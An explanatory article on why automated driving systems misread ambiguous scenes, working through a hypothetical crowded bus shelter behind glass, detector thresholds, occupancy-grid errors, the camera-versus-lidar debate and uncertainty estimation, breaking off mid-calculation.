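# Why automated driving fails in ambiguous situations

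## What is an automated driving system, and what makes a scene ambiguous?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task, within stated limits, without a human driver. Most people encounter one as a robotaxi, a ride-hailing car with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a sister company of Google, was the first to offer such rides, in 2020. It provides more than half a million trips a week, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian-language news report from late 2026. Amazon's Zoox and Tesla also run robotaxis. The cars handle ordinary traffic well, but Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that they struggle when conditions become uncertain, as with smoke, flooded streets, construction zones and school buses.

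### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a robotaxi is driving down a city street and a pedestrian is standing near the kerb. About ten times a second, the sensors produce a new set of measurements, called a frame. Cameras record brightness and colour, which is enough to read a traffic light or tell a coat from a lamp post, but the system has to infer distance from the images. Lidar emits laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 200 nanoseconds came from a surface about 30 metres away, and many thousands of echoes form a point cloud, a three-dimensional set of measured points on surfaces. Radar uses radio waves and gives a much coarser picture, but the change in the echo's frequency directly shows how fast an object is approaching or receding, and rain and fog interfere with it less.

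Perception is the part of the system that merges these sensor measurements into an account of what is around the car. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) describes this account as an environment model, which may include maps of free and occupied space. Free space is the area the system treats as open to drive into. Perception also keeps a list of objects with the class, position and speed of each, for example a pedestrian, two metres from the lane, standing still.

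The occupied-space map and the object list can disagree. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) analyses the 2023 crash in San Francisco in which another vehicle hit a pedestrian and a robotaxi from the company Cruise then struck and dragged her. The robotaxi had been tracking the woman as an object, but its object list lost her, and that tracking played no part when the car finally braked hard. It braked because the occupied-space map showed something unidentified filling the road straight ahead.

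The system then predicts where other road users will go. It has to predict some way ahead because a passenger car at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop (Goodall, 2014, *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*), but nobody can forecast the surrounding traffic accurately over that time. The planner uses the environment model and the forecasts to choose a path and a speed. Control software converts that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands, and by then the next frame has arrived.

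Ullrich and colleagues regard this chain of separate modules as the current state of the art, with neural networks doing a growing share of the work inside each one. Engineers can test a module against its specification and replace it without re-examining the whole car. An end-to-end model instead uses one trained network to map sensor data to a driving path. This removes the hand-written interfaces that limit what passes between stages, but engineers can no longer check intermediate results, which Ullrich and colleagues consider an added problem for safety and for explaining what the car did.

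### Who is driving, and where

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, the technology assists a human driver, who must watch the road throughout even if the car steers and brakes. Tesla sells a Level 2 product under the name Full Self-Driving. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over on request. Level 4, which includes robotaxis, doesn't require a human to take over. IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* describes Level 4 cars as performing "all safety-critical driving functions in certain areas and under defined weather conditions". A Level 5 car would do this everywhere, but none exists.

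For unclear scenes, the practical difference between levels of automation is who handles them. One driver interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of people who drive with assistance, said that his car would seem to take the wrong road at complicated junctions, and that he would usually take over. A robotaxi passenger cannot do that. Level 3 falls between the two, since the driver has to take over when warned. American highway guidance allows a driver 200 to 400 metres to take in an unusual situation at 100 km/h, which Goodall converts to between 7 and 14 seconds. A car heading for a crowd may reach it in less than 14 seconds, and if the software has misread the crowd, nothing would trigger a warning.

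The "certain areas" and "defined conditions" of Level 4 make up the operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is meant to work. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) quotes the SAE definition, which lists geography, time of day and particular road features among the possible limits. Leaving the domain can be dangerous. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane because it could not continue. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, drivers steered around it for over two minutes before an SUV trying to pass hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Regulators can also shrink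 a domain. Mondo reports that California barred Waymo from driverless freeway trips in late 2026 after its cars had entered work zones and tried to get around a police roadblock.

However, a design domain is of limited use against ambiguity, because it specifies roads, speeds and weather but can't cover every arrangement of people and objects that might appear on those roads. A crowded bus stop on a dry afternoon can be ambiguous even though it is well within the domain of any city robotaxi.

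### Bad data, strange objects, unclear meaning

Engineers call a system brittle when it performs well in familiar conditions but fails without warning after a small or unfamiliar change. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car-parts maker Bosch, give the example of a network that misses a stop sign because somewhere in the scene there is an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to fool it. The safety standard ISO 21448 calls this kind of weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system works as designed but the design is not capable enough. The weakness can go unnoticed until a triggering condition, in this case the patch, causes an error. Even then, the error does not always cause harm. If the network mistakes a new type of sign that requires stopping for a different sign that also requires stopping, the car still stops.

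Quite different triggers end up under the one phrase that the car "got confused", and they need different cures.

Sometimes the sensor data are poor. Heavy snow and rain interfere with both lidar and cameras, as John Dolan of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute explains in Business Insider's *6 scenarios self-driving cars still can't handle*. The article is older, but the problem remains. In a snowstorm, the sensors produce bad measurements of an ordinary pedestrian, and better sensors or a lower speed would help.

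An unfamiliar object can make a scene ambiguous even when the sensors measure it very well. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters. Many of the datasets used to train perception networks contain no scooter riders, so a network would generally classify one as a pedestrian, and the planner would then have to handle a pedestrian moving at the speed of a bicycle. Semiconductor Engineering's *Weird Incidents Reveal L5 Challenges* reports that kangaroos and swans have also caused problems for cars. The obvious remedy is to add more examples of such objects to the training data.

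A scene can also be ambiguous when the sensors work and every object is familiar. Goodall gives the simple example of a car that has correctly classified a pedestrian on the pavement but must still work out whether she is about to step into the road or is just standing there. The University of Copenhagen (2023) describes a video of a driverless car getting this wrong in the United States. A family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street, and the parents waved the car on. It stopped beside them for 11 seconds, then moved off just as they began to cross, and they had to jump back. A human driver would have understood the wave. Perception software sorts objects into broad classes, and Stockholm University's *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024) points out that every human-shaped blob counts as a pedestrian, whether the person is marching in a demonstration or running after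 a bus.

A map of free space, or open road, has the same weakness. Ullrich and colleagues compare two roads where this map looks similar. One is a motorway with a queue in the right lane, where a car can use the open lane. On the other, a school bus is waiting, a school across the road has just let out, and children may step out from between the parked cars. Even the legal speed may be too fast there, and a driver's judgement might depend on whether it is a weekday or a holiday.

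A scene is ambiguous when its sensor data fit more than one interpretation and those interpretations call for different driving. A network may be unable to tell a shop-window mannequin from a shopper, but that doesn't make the scene ambiguous in this sense, because the car drives past either way. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, describes a real case from a study in which the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted ordinary cars with sensors and searched the recordings for near-crashes. In a harmless manoeuvre called the "flying pass", a driver races up to a stopped queue and swings into a turning lane at the last moment. This often looked the same in the data as a near-crash, so the researchers had to watch video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm.

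On the street, these problems can occur together. In late 2026, a delivery robot in Tallinn crossed against a red light and a bus braked hard, injuring nine passengers. The robot's maker, Starship Technologies, cited [several causes](#), including darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights and a faulty light sensor.

 El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* carries the company's account.

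### The bus shelter

A robotaxi might approach a bus shelter in dry weather while a dozen people wait inside, shoulder to shoulder, behind a glass panel. The cameras, lidar and radar all work, and the training data included plenty of people, glass and bus stops. The perception system still detects no pedestrians and marks the shelter as free space, because little in the sensor data resembles a separate person when people are packed tightly behind glass. The shelter is a few metres from the lane, so the planner could steer into it to avoid, say, a lorry swerving towards the car.

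The case is an illustration, and no documented crash of exactly this kind is known. *The trolley problem* (Broussard, 2019) contains the closest published example, an imagined autonomous Mercedes skidding towards children at a school bus stop next to a tree, and asks in effect whom the car should save. That dilemma arises only if the car has recognised the children, whereas the planner's data in the shelter case include no people.

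For that to happen at the shelter, the occupied-space map and the object list would both have to be wrong about the same spot at the same moment. In the Cruise crash, the map still registered an obstacle after the list had stopped being useful. Needing both errors makes the case less likely, but how much less is hard to say, because the map and the list draw on the same sensors and the same pane of glass can cause errors in both. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) describes an attempt to give a vehicle a second viewpoint, in which ceiling-mounted lidars at two trade-fair bus stops sent the positions of detected pedestrians to an automated shuttle.

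### Missing people, and reporting people who are not there

Perception at the shelter misses something that is there, which is a false negative. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and more of these are on record. The Autopian reported that a Li L9, a Chinese car, braked sharply at just under 50 mph beneath a billboard showing vans while a human was driving. The owner blamed the emergency braking system for mistaking the picture for real traffic, and a rear-end collision reportedly followed. Antena 3's *O mașină fără șofer a frânat brusc* cites University of York researchers for a story that a driverless car in London made an emergency stop for the actors on a film poster on the side of a bus. The broadcaster does not name the car's maker, so this is best treated as an anecdote. A test for *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*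 (2024) is better documented. The safety driver thought a traffic cone had stopped the car, but the researchers' diagnostic tool indicated that it had stopped for a stationary vehicle that did not exist.

A false negative is much worse than a false positive. The later parts of the system cannot easily make up for it, because prediction makes no forecast for people who are missing from the environment model, and the planner attaches no penalty to driving through them. The result may be several deaths, whereas a false positive usually causes a jolt and a delay of a few seconds.

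Stopping is usually safe, but not always. Engadget, citing a TechCrunch investigation, reports that Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered dozens of injuries in 2025. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Stopping for a real person can also lead to a crash. In August 2026 an empty Waymo stopped in a travel lane in Denver, at a spot with no stop sign, signal or marked crosswalk. The company said the car was yielding to a pedestrian waiting on the kerb. The van driver behind it managed to stop, but the next driver hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both drivers had minor injuries. The van driver told CBS News that he saw nobody crossing (*Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*).

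Goodall's paper on crash decisions has a formula for weighing such outcomes:

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

The expected harm of a path is the sum, over each possible outcome x, of its severity s(x) multiplied by its probability P on that path. The path with the lowest expected harm is the safest. In the shelter example, suppose that hitting people is 1,000 times as bad as a needless hard stop (an invented figure), and let p be the probability that people are standing there. Driving in then has an expected harm of 1,000 × p, and stopping has an expected harm of 1 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1 in 1,001, so the car should stop if p is above about one in a thousand.

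A car that behaved like this would stop often, since it passes far more empty shelters, posters and reflections than hidden crowds, and each stop exposes it to a crash like the one in Denver. Goodall makes the same point about the flying pass, arguing that a car designed to guarantee safety would have to dodge many harmless manoeuvres every day, which he calls "both impractical and dangerous". The calculation also depends heavily on p. If the perception system estimates a one-in-a-million chance that people are in the shelter, a severity of 1,000 is far too small to make the car stop.

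## How can a car take a crowd at a bus shelter for empty space?

A perception system can estimate a one-in-a-million chance that a crowded bus shelter contains people, even when all the system's parts are working. The sensors return weak or misleading measurements of the crowd, and the detector fails to identify pedestrians from them, while the occupied-space map accumulates evidence that the ground is clear.

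For example, suppose the road is straight and the people stand in a row along the pavement, behind a glass panel parallel to the road. The panel is 3 metres to the side of the car's path, and the car is 30 metres away.

### What comes back from the glass

A clear glass pane passes about 92% of the light that hits it head-on, so a lidar pulse that goes through it to a person and back loses only about 15% of its strength to the glass. At a shallow angle, the same pane reflects much more of the light. From 30 metres back, the line of sight meets the panel at less than 6 degrees to its surface. Ordinary glass passes about 28% of the light at that angle, as calculated from Fresnel's equations for reflection. The pulse has to pass through the glass twice, so less than a tenth of the normal echo comes back from the people.

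The rest of the pulse bounces off the pane and carries on up the street until it hits something, perhaps a parked van. The van's echo returns by the same route. The lidar records only the direction in which it fired and the time the echo took, so it places the van on a straight line through the glass, beyond the people. The point cloud now contains a surface that isn't there, and the laser appears to have travelled through the crowd to reach it.

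A camera pointed at the glass panel records the people and a reflection of the street on top of each other. The people may be barely visible, because the street is usually brighter than the inside of a shelter and the glass reflects more strongly at this angle. Glare from a low sun makes this worse by pushing pixels to their maximum value, where they hold no detail.

Radio waves partly pass through glass, but the shelter's metal frame returns a much stronger echo than a human body does, and car radar is often too coarse to separate the two. Radar detects moving objects best, and people waiting for a bus mostly stand still.

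Some of the people are out of sight. Those at the front of the row hide those behind them, and many shelters have an advertising panel at one end that blocks the view completely.

The view does improve as the car approaches. From 5 metres back, the line of sight meets the panel at about 30 degrees, and the glass passes roughly 85% of the light. That is too late to be of use. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, give a simple formula for stopping distance in metres:

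d = s · r / 3.6 + s² / (250 · f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds and f is the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. At 30 mph (48 km/h), with a one-second reaction and dry asphalt (f = 0.75), the car needs about 26 metres to stop. On wet asphalt (f = 0.25) it needs about 51, so at 30 metres it would be too close to stop in time.

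### Boxes, scores and deleted neighbours

A typical camera detector draws rectangular boxes on the image and gives each one a class from a fixed list and a score between 0 and 1. COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers often use for training, has 80 classes, including person, bench and stop sign. It has no class for a crowd behind a reflective panel, so a network trained on it has to detect the people individually or return nothing.

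The score looks like a probability, but it can be read as one only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The software discards every box that scores below a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and reflections have lowered the scores of the three most visible people to 0.45, 0.4 and 0.3. The software discards all three boxes, and the planner receives the same empty list that it would get from an empty shelter.

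Discarding all three boxes loses a lot of evidence. If their scores were accurate and independent probabilities, the chance that all three were wrong would be 0.55 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 0.23, which leaves a 77% chance that at least one person was standing there. The same glass affects all three boxes, so they aren't independent, but the highest score alone would still give a 45% chance. A lower cut-off would keep these boxes, but it would also keep many posters, mannequins and reflections that score about the same.

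Detectors usually propose several slightly shifted boxes for one person, so after the cut-off, a second deletion step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. Overlap is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

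Suppose two people's boxes are equally tall and 60 cm wide, with one box 15 cm to the side of the other. The boxes share a strip 45 cm wide and cover 75 cm between them, so their overlap is 45/75, or 0.6. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the lower-scoring box, which removes one of the two people from the list. This step cannot distinguish two boxes on one person from two people standing close together.

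The software deletes more boxes when the row runs along the pavement, because the row is then nearly end-on to the approaching car. From 30 metres away, someone standing 60 cm behind the first person appears only 6 cm to the side. By the same arithmetic, the boxes of the next four people overlap the first box by about 0.82, 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43. If scores fall with distance, the software keeps the first person's box, deletes the next three, keeps the fifth and so on, leaving three boxes for a row of twelve people.

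Three pedestrians should still be enough to keep the car out. Suppression always keeps the highest-scoring box in a cluster, so it can remove some of the people in a crowd but not all of them. The list can be empty only if the detector missed each person in the shelter or scored them below the cut-off. Engineers can make suppression remove fewer people by raising the overlap limit, though this leaves more duplicates, or they can use a detector such as DETR, which Facebook's AI researchers designed to work without suppression.

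### Hidden signs and yellow raincoats

Scores can collapse when something hides part of an object. Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology measured this with five camera detectors, including DETR, all trained on COCO. In a simulator, a car drove towards a stop sign at 30 mph. The researchers varied the cloud, rain, fog and position of the sun, and put objects such as a parked ambulance in front of the sign. A first set of 972 scenarios combined three levels of each of five weather settings with four degrees of obstruction. A second set of 1,056 added harsher weather, more kinds of obstruction and altered signs.

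The researchers counted any score below 0.20 as zero and averaged the five detectors' scores. They considered perception safe if the average reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance and didn't drop below 0.75 afterward. This test is demanding because if one detector misses the sign, the other four must average almost 0.94.

Many of the simulated drives passed. But when the ambulance partly covered the sign in clear weather, the average was effectively zero at the stopping distance and didn't reach 0.75 until the car was within 13.55 metres. On a rainy night, it rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 as the car got closer, and then recovered. Fog and a low sun were the worst weather settings.

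The researchers then drove a real car towards a real stop sign partly blocked by a person. A human stayed in control, and the detectors received only the camera images, although the car also had lidar and radar. At 10 mph, the average score was high from 28 metres down to 12. It fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. A planner that acted on each frame as it arrived might have started to brake, released the brakes and then braked again.

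The result was worse at 25 mph. The average score stayed close to zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres, and passed 0.75 only at about 13 metres. By the stopping formula, a car that waited for that score would still be doing about 22 mph when it reached the sign. All five detectors missed the sign throughout, so comparing them would have raised no alarm. DETR, which doesn't use non-maximum suppression, was one of the five, which suggests that removing that step isn't enough.

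These runs show that the failure happens, but not how often. Each speed had one run, the only target was a stop sign, and the detectors were general-purpose models not tuned for a robotaxi. The researchers also acknowledge that the simulator's images aren't photorealistic. A robotaxi combines evidence across frames and sensors, which might have compensated for the brief dip at 10 mph. It's harder to see how combining camera images alone would have helped at 25 mph, since they provided almost no evidence until the car was too close.

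*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) reports simulator tests of Apollo 7.0, driving software that the Chinese company Baidu released in late 2021. The tests used 300 five-second scenes with camera and lidar combined, and measured the share of frames in which Apollo detected each obstacle. In the median scene, it detected cars in 80% of frames and pedestrians in only 30%. The scenes contained one to three obstacles, so crowding can't explain the gap.

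In one of the longer runs, Apollo detected a pedestrian in about 45% of frames during the four seconds before hitting them. Detection became steady roughly half a second before the collision, too late to brake. The percentages don't describe ordinary traffic, because the software is old and a search procedure chose the scenes for activating parts of the neural networks that earlier scenes had left unused. But they do show that pedestrians can be much harder to detect reliably than cars, even for software with lidar.

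A detector can also give a low score to a person in full view because of their clothing. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says his team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data had apparently included neither rain nor construction zones. Data collected only in fair weather contains few yellow raincoats but plenty of yellow signs, so a network trained on it can learn that yellow things are signs. This is an expert's account rather than a measurement, since Koopman doesn't name the system or say how many people it missed.

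Such a system might fail at the shelter on a wet day, even with no glass in the way. Koopman also asks what would happen if a student at a street corner wore a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. The system might detect a pedestrian, or it might detect a stop sign instead.

### Braking for a film advert

The opposite mistake, seeing people where there are none, is easier to notice because the car stops. In a story that DM News' *Driverless Car Slams Brakes After Mistaking Bus Advert for Pedestrians* traces to The Telegraph, a British newspaper, a driverless car braked for the life-sized figures on a bus poster for the film *The Man from U.N.C.L.E.* Nobody was hurt.

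Guessing Headlights, a motoring site, attributes the account to Professor John McDermid, who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles. The film came out in 2015, so the stop may have happened long before the recent reports about it.

The technology site EFTM reported a similar case, based on a single tweet, involving Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. The car reportedly kept stopping because it mistook a picture of the radio presenter Ben Fordham on a bus for a pedestrian about to step out.

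A single image gives a detector little basis for distinguishing a sharp, life-sized photograph of a person from a real person. Lidar can help because it measures distance, so it would show a poster as a flat panel, whereas a real body would stand out by 20 or 30 cm. Engineers can also train the detector to ignore printed people, but it may then ignore real people at a bus shelter, because people behind a framed sheet of glass look rather like a poster.

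### From "nothing detected" to "nothing there"

An empty object list shouldn't be enough to make a car drive into the shelter. The occupied-space map, which is supposed to register anything solid whether or not the detector can identify it, also has to be wrong.

A common form of this map is the occupancy grid. It divides the ground around the car into small squares, perhaps 20 cm across, and stores the probability that each one is occupied. Each square starts at 0.5, which means the system has no information about it. When a lidar pulse comes back from a surface, the software raises the probability for the square where the surface is. It also lowers the probability for every square the pulse crossed on the way, because an obstacle there should have stopped it.

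The lidar has placed the reflected van beyond the crowd, so the software records the pulse as having crossed the squares where the people are standing. Suppose the software allows for some error by treating each such reading as weak evidence, so that a single reading lowers the probability that a square is occupied only from 0.5 to 0.4.

Grids usually combine readings by multiplying odds, which are the probability that a square is occupied divided by the probability that it is empty. At 0.5 the odds are 1. Each reading multiplies them by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so ten readings give:

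odds = (0.4 / 0.6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0173

probability = 0.0173 / (1 + 0.0173) ≈ 0.017

At ten frames a second, one second of looking at the glass turns "perhaps slightly more likely empty than not" into a 98% chance that nobody is there. After 18 readings, still in under two seconds, the probability that someone is there falls below one in a thousand, even though none of the readings was strong. In the earlier example, which used an invented figure for the harm of hitting people, stopping was no longer worth it at roughly that level.

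The multiplication is correct only if the readings are independent, given what is in the square. Ten flips of a coin provide ten pieces of evidence about the coin, but ten pulses that bounce off the same pane towards the same van provide hardly more than one, because whatever made the first reading wrong also made the other nine wrong. If the cause is completely shared, the right answer after ten readings is still 0.4.

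There are cases in between. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair of readings has a correlation of ρ, then n readings are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0.5, ten readings count as about 1.8 independent ones, and the probability comes out at 0.32, nearly 20 times the figure stored in the grid. But the software has no value for ρ, which is low for random sensor noise and high for errors caused by glass.

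A brick wall is safer than a window in this respect because no pulse gets past it. The squares behind the wall stay at 0.5, meaning unknown, and a planner can treat them as closed. Glass produces readings from behind it, so the ground there appears to have been checked. A similar error can happen without glass, because some planners treat any square below a fixed probability as drivable. If that threshold is above 0.5, they count ground the sensors have never measured as free space.

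Mapping software often limits how close a square's probability of being occupied can get to 0 or 1. A minimum of 0.12, for instance, would have kept the shelter squares from falling to 0.017. The same minimum applies to clear road, however, so the planner would have to allow driving over squares with a nominal one-in-eight chance of being occupied. Changing the viewpoint is better, because the reflection shifts as the car moves and new readings have less in common with the old ones. The car needs to gather those readings while it still has room to stop, so slowing down near the shelter would help.

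### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

Every sensor has weaknesses, so fitting several kinds seems the obvious precaution. Waymo's robotaxis combine cameras with lidar and radar. Tesla started to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Engineers, regulators and Tesla customers have argued about that choice ever since.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the company's reasons in a post quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR [signal-to-noise ratio]," he wrote. He argued that because people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, cameras and artificial neural networks are the way to a general solution.

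The point about noise has merit. When radar reports an obstacle and the camera shows an open road, the software must choose which reading to act on. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports something, it brakes for every false positive from both, and radar produces many of them from metal signs and bridges. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, it misses anything that either sensor fails to detect. A second sensor helps only if the software can work out which one is wrong. The comparison with human eyes is weaker, since it shows at most that driving by sight is possible, and people also crash in fog and glare.

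Tesla's best evidence is its collision record. *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (Teslarati, 2026) reports that Teslas with Full Self-Driving engaged covered 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between crashes severe enough to set off an airbag. Tesla prefers to compare this with its estimate for the average American car, about 699,000 miles. A fairer baseline is Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on, which covered about 2.1 million miles between such crashes. They still had 2.4 to 2.7 times as many severe crashes per mile as Teslas using Full Self-Driving.

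However, a human supervised all of those miles, so the figures measure the driver and the system together. They also don't compare cars that use radar with cars that don't, which is what the dispute is about. Some crashes may also be missing from the figures. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, US senators pointed out that Tesla receives no data when a crash destroys the car's communication equipment, as reportedly happened in several fatal cases.

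The case for several kinds of sensor is that they fail for different reasons. Glare can blind a camera but has much less effect on lidar, which supplies its own light, and hardly any on radar. Low visibility in general has little effect on radar, but heavy rain and snow interfere with lidar, so Jalopnik overstates lidar's reliability when it argues that low visibility has little effect on either.

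In the Apollo tests, camera and lidar together did best and the camera alone did worst. Adding the camera to the lidar greatly reduced false positives, but Pham and colleagues found a smaller improvement in the share of real obstacles detected, which is what would matter at the shelter. The comparison is also unfair to Tesla's approach, because Baidu designed Apollo for several sensors, and a system designed around cameras might do much better with cameras alone.

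Road evidence against Tesla's system comes from an inquiry by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, into Full Self-Driving crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, with six more incidents still to be examined.

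In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A car that takes a crowd at a bus shelter for empty space fails in the same way. NHTSA also believes that limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

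Tesla says it has improved the software that detects poor visibility. By its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also notes a claim from an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of performance in glare. In March 2026 the agency still didn't know which cars had the updated detection software.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a 24-part demand for information as part of its investigation. One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla longer for some of them. The investigation was still under way after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California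 on 13 October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators have not confirmed this.

The agency is asking whether the system detects that its cameras are impaired and warns the driver in time. A recall on those grounds wouldn't prove that cameras alone can never be enough. But the crashes weaken Tesla's position, because a system with one kind of sensor depends entirely on detecting when that sensor has stopped working, and Tesla's system apparently failed to do so in these cases. For glare and darkness, the argument for radar or lidar looks much stronger than the argument for cameras alone.

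At the shelter their advantage is smaller. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one person in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both sensors miss the same person only once in 10,000. If half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as a pane of glass at a shallow angle, both miss about one person in 200, 50 times as many. A third sensor on the same roof would face the same pane. A lidar mounted at the stop, like those that sent pedestrian positions to the trade-fair shuttle, would detect the people from the other side of the glass.

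## Can the system tell when it does not know?

A car could avoid the crowded bus shelter without detecting a single person if its software accounted for the poor view and treated "nobody there" as uncertain. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate that uncertainty. The best now work well on strange objects lying in the road but are much less useful at the shelter.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

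A model's uncertainty can come from gaps in what it has learned (epistemic uncertainty) or from the input itself, for example from sensor noise (aleatoric uncertainty). More training data would reduce only epistemic uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) uses this division in its review of methods for finding unknown objects on the road.

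The shelter involves both kinds of uncertainty. If the training images contained few crowds behind glass, part of the uncertainty is epistemic, and a few thousand labelled pictures of busy bus stops would probably reduce it. But the glass may also make a full shelter and an empty one produce almost the same measurements. That part of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and no amount of training data would remove it.

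If a car would have to guess from its current viewpoint, slowing down and getting a better angle gives it a new input with less aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is harder to reduce on the spot, because nobody can retrain the network in the two seconds before the car arrives.

### Why a score of 0.9 does not mean 90%

The obvious place to look for doubt is the network's own score. A classifier's last layer produces one raw number, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into scores:

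score of class i = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax formula turns any list of numbers into positive scores that add up to 1, as probabilities do, but it does not depend on how often the network is right. With two classes, logits of 4 and 0 give scores of 0.98 and 0.02. Logits of 2 and 0 lead to the same choice, with a score of 0.88.

Training tends to push the scores up. The usual penalty for each training image is −ln(score of the correct class), which is 0.105 at a score of 0.9 and 0.010 at 0.99. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can therefore still lower the penalty by becoming more confident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 110-layer network with an older five-layer one on small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average score closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper network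 was more accurate but its scores were far too high. During one training run, test errors fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse, so choosing the most accurate network can mean choosing worse probabilities. These networks are old, and the size of the problem may be quite different in a current robotaxi.

In a calibrated model, about 80 of every 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 are right. The standard measure of how far a model falls short of this is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Engineers sort n test predictions into M bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy:

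ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is their average score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average score of 0.95 and 90% of them are right, while the other 400 average 0.70 and 60% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 0.07.

A simple fix called temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, which engineers choose using held-out data. Dividing by 2 would turn the 0.98 above into 0.88. The classes stay in the same order, so accuracy doesn't change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked surprisingly well on most of their datasets.

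However, even perfect calibration wouldn't make the car safe at the shelter, because calibration is averaged over whatever mix of scenes the engineers tested. Suppose the software marks 10,000 patches of pavement as empty, each with a score of 0.99, and 9,900 of them are empty, so the ECE is zero. All 100 errors could still be at crowded bus shelters, and the system could be wrong at every crowded shelter it meets.

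### Asking five models

Bayesian deep learning starts from the fact that many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well. The more their predictions for a new image differ, the less the training data determine the answer.

Engineers cannot run every possible setting of a large network, so they use a few. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times on the same image, with random parts switched off each time. Both methods require several times as much computation as running one network once.

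Suppose five models estimate the probability that the shelter contains people, and their answers are 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The average is 0.5. Five models that all answer 0.5 have the same average, but only the first group disagrees. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, can separate the two groups. For a yes-or-no question it is:

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

This gives 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.47 bits at 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the answer is certain. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, set out the usual calculation. The entropy of the average answer is the total uncertainty, and the average of the models' separate entropies is the aleatoric part. The difference is called mutual information, and it is the epistemic part:

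models that disagree: 1 − (4 × 0.469 + 1) / 5 ≈ 0.42 bits

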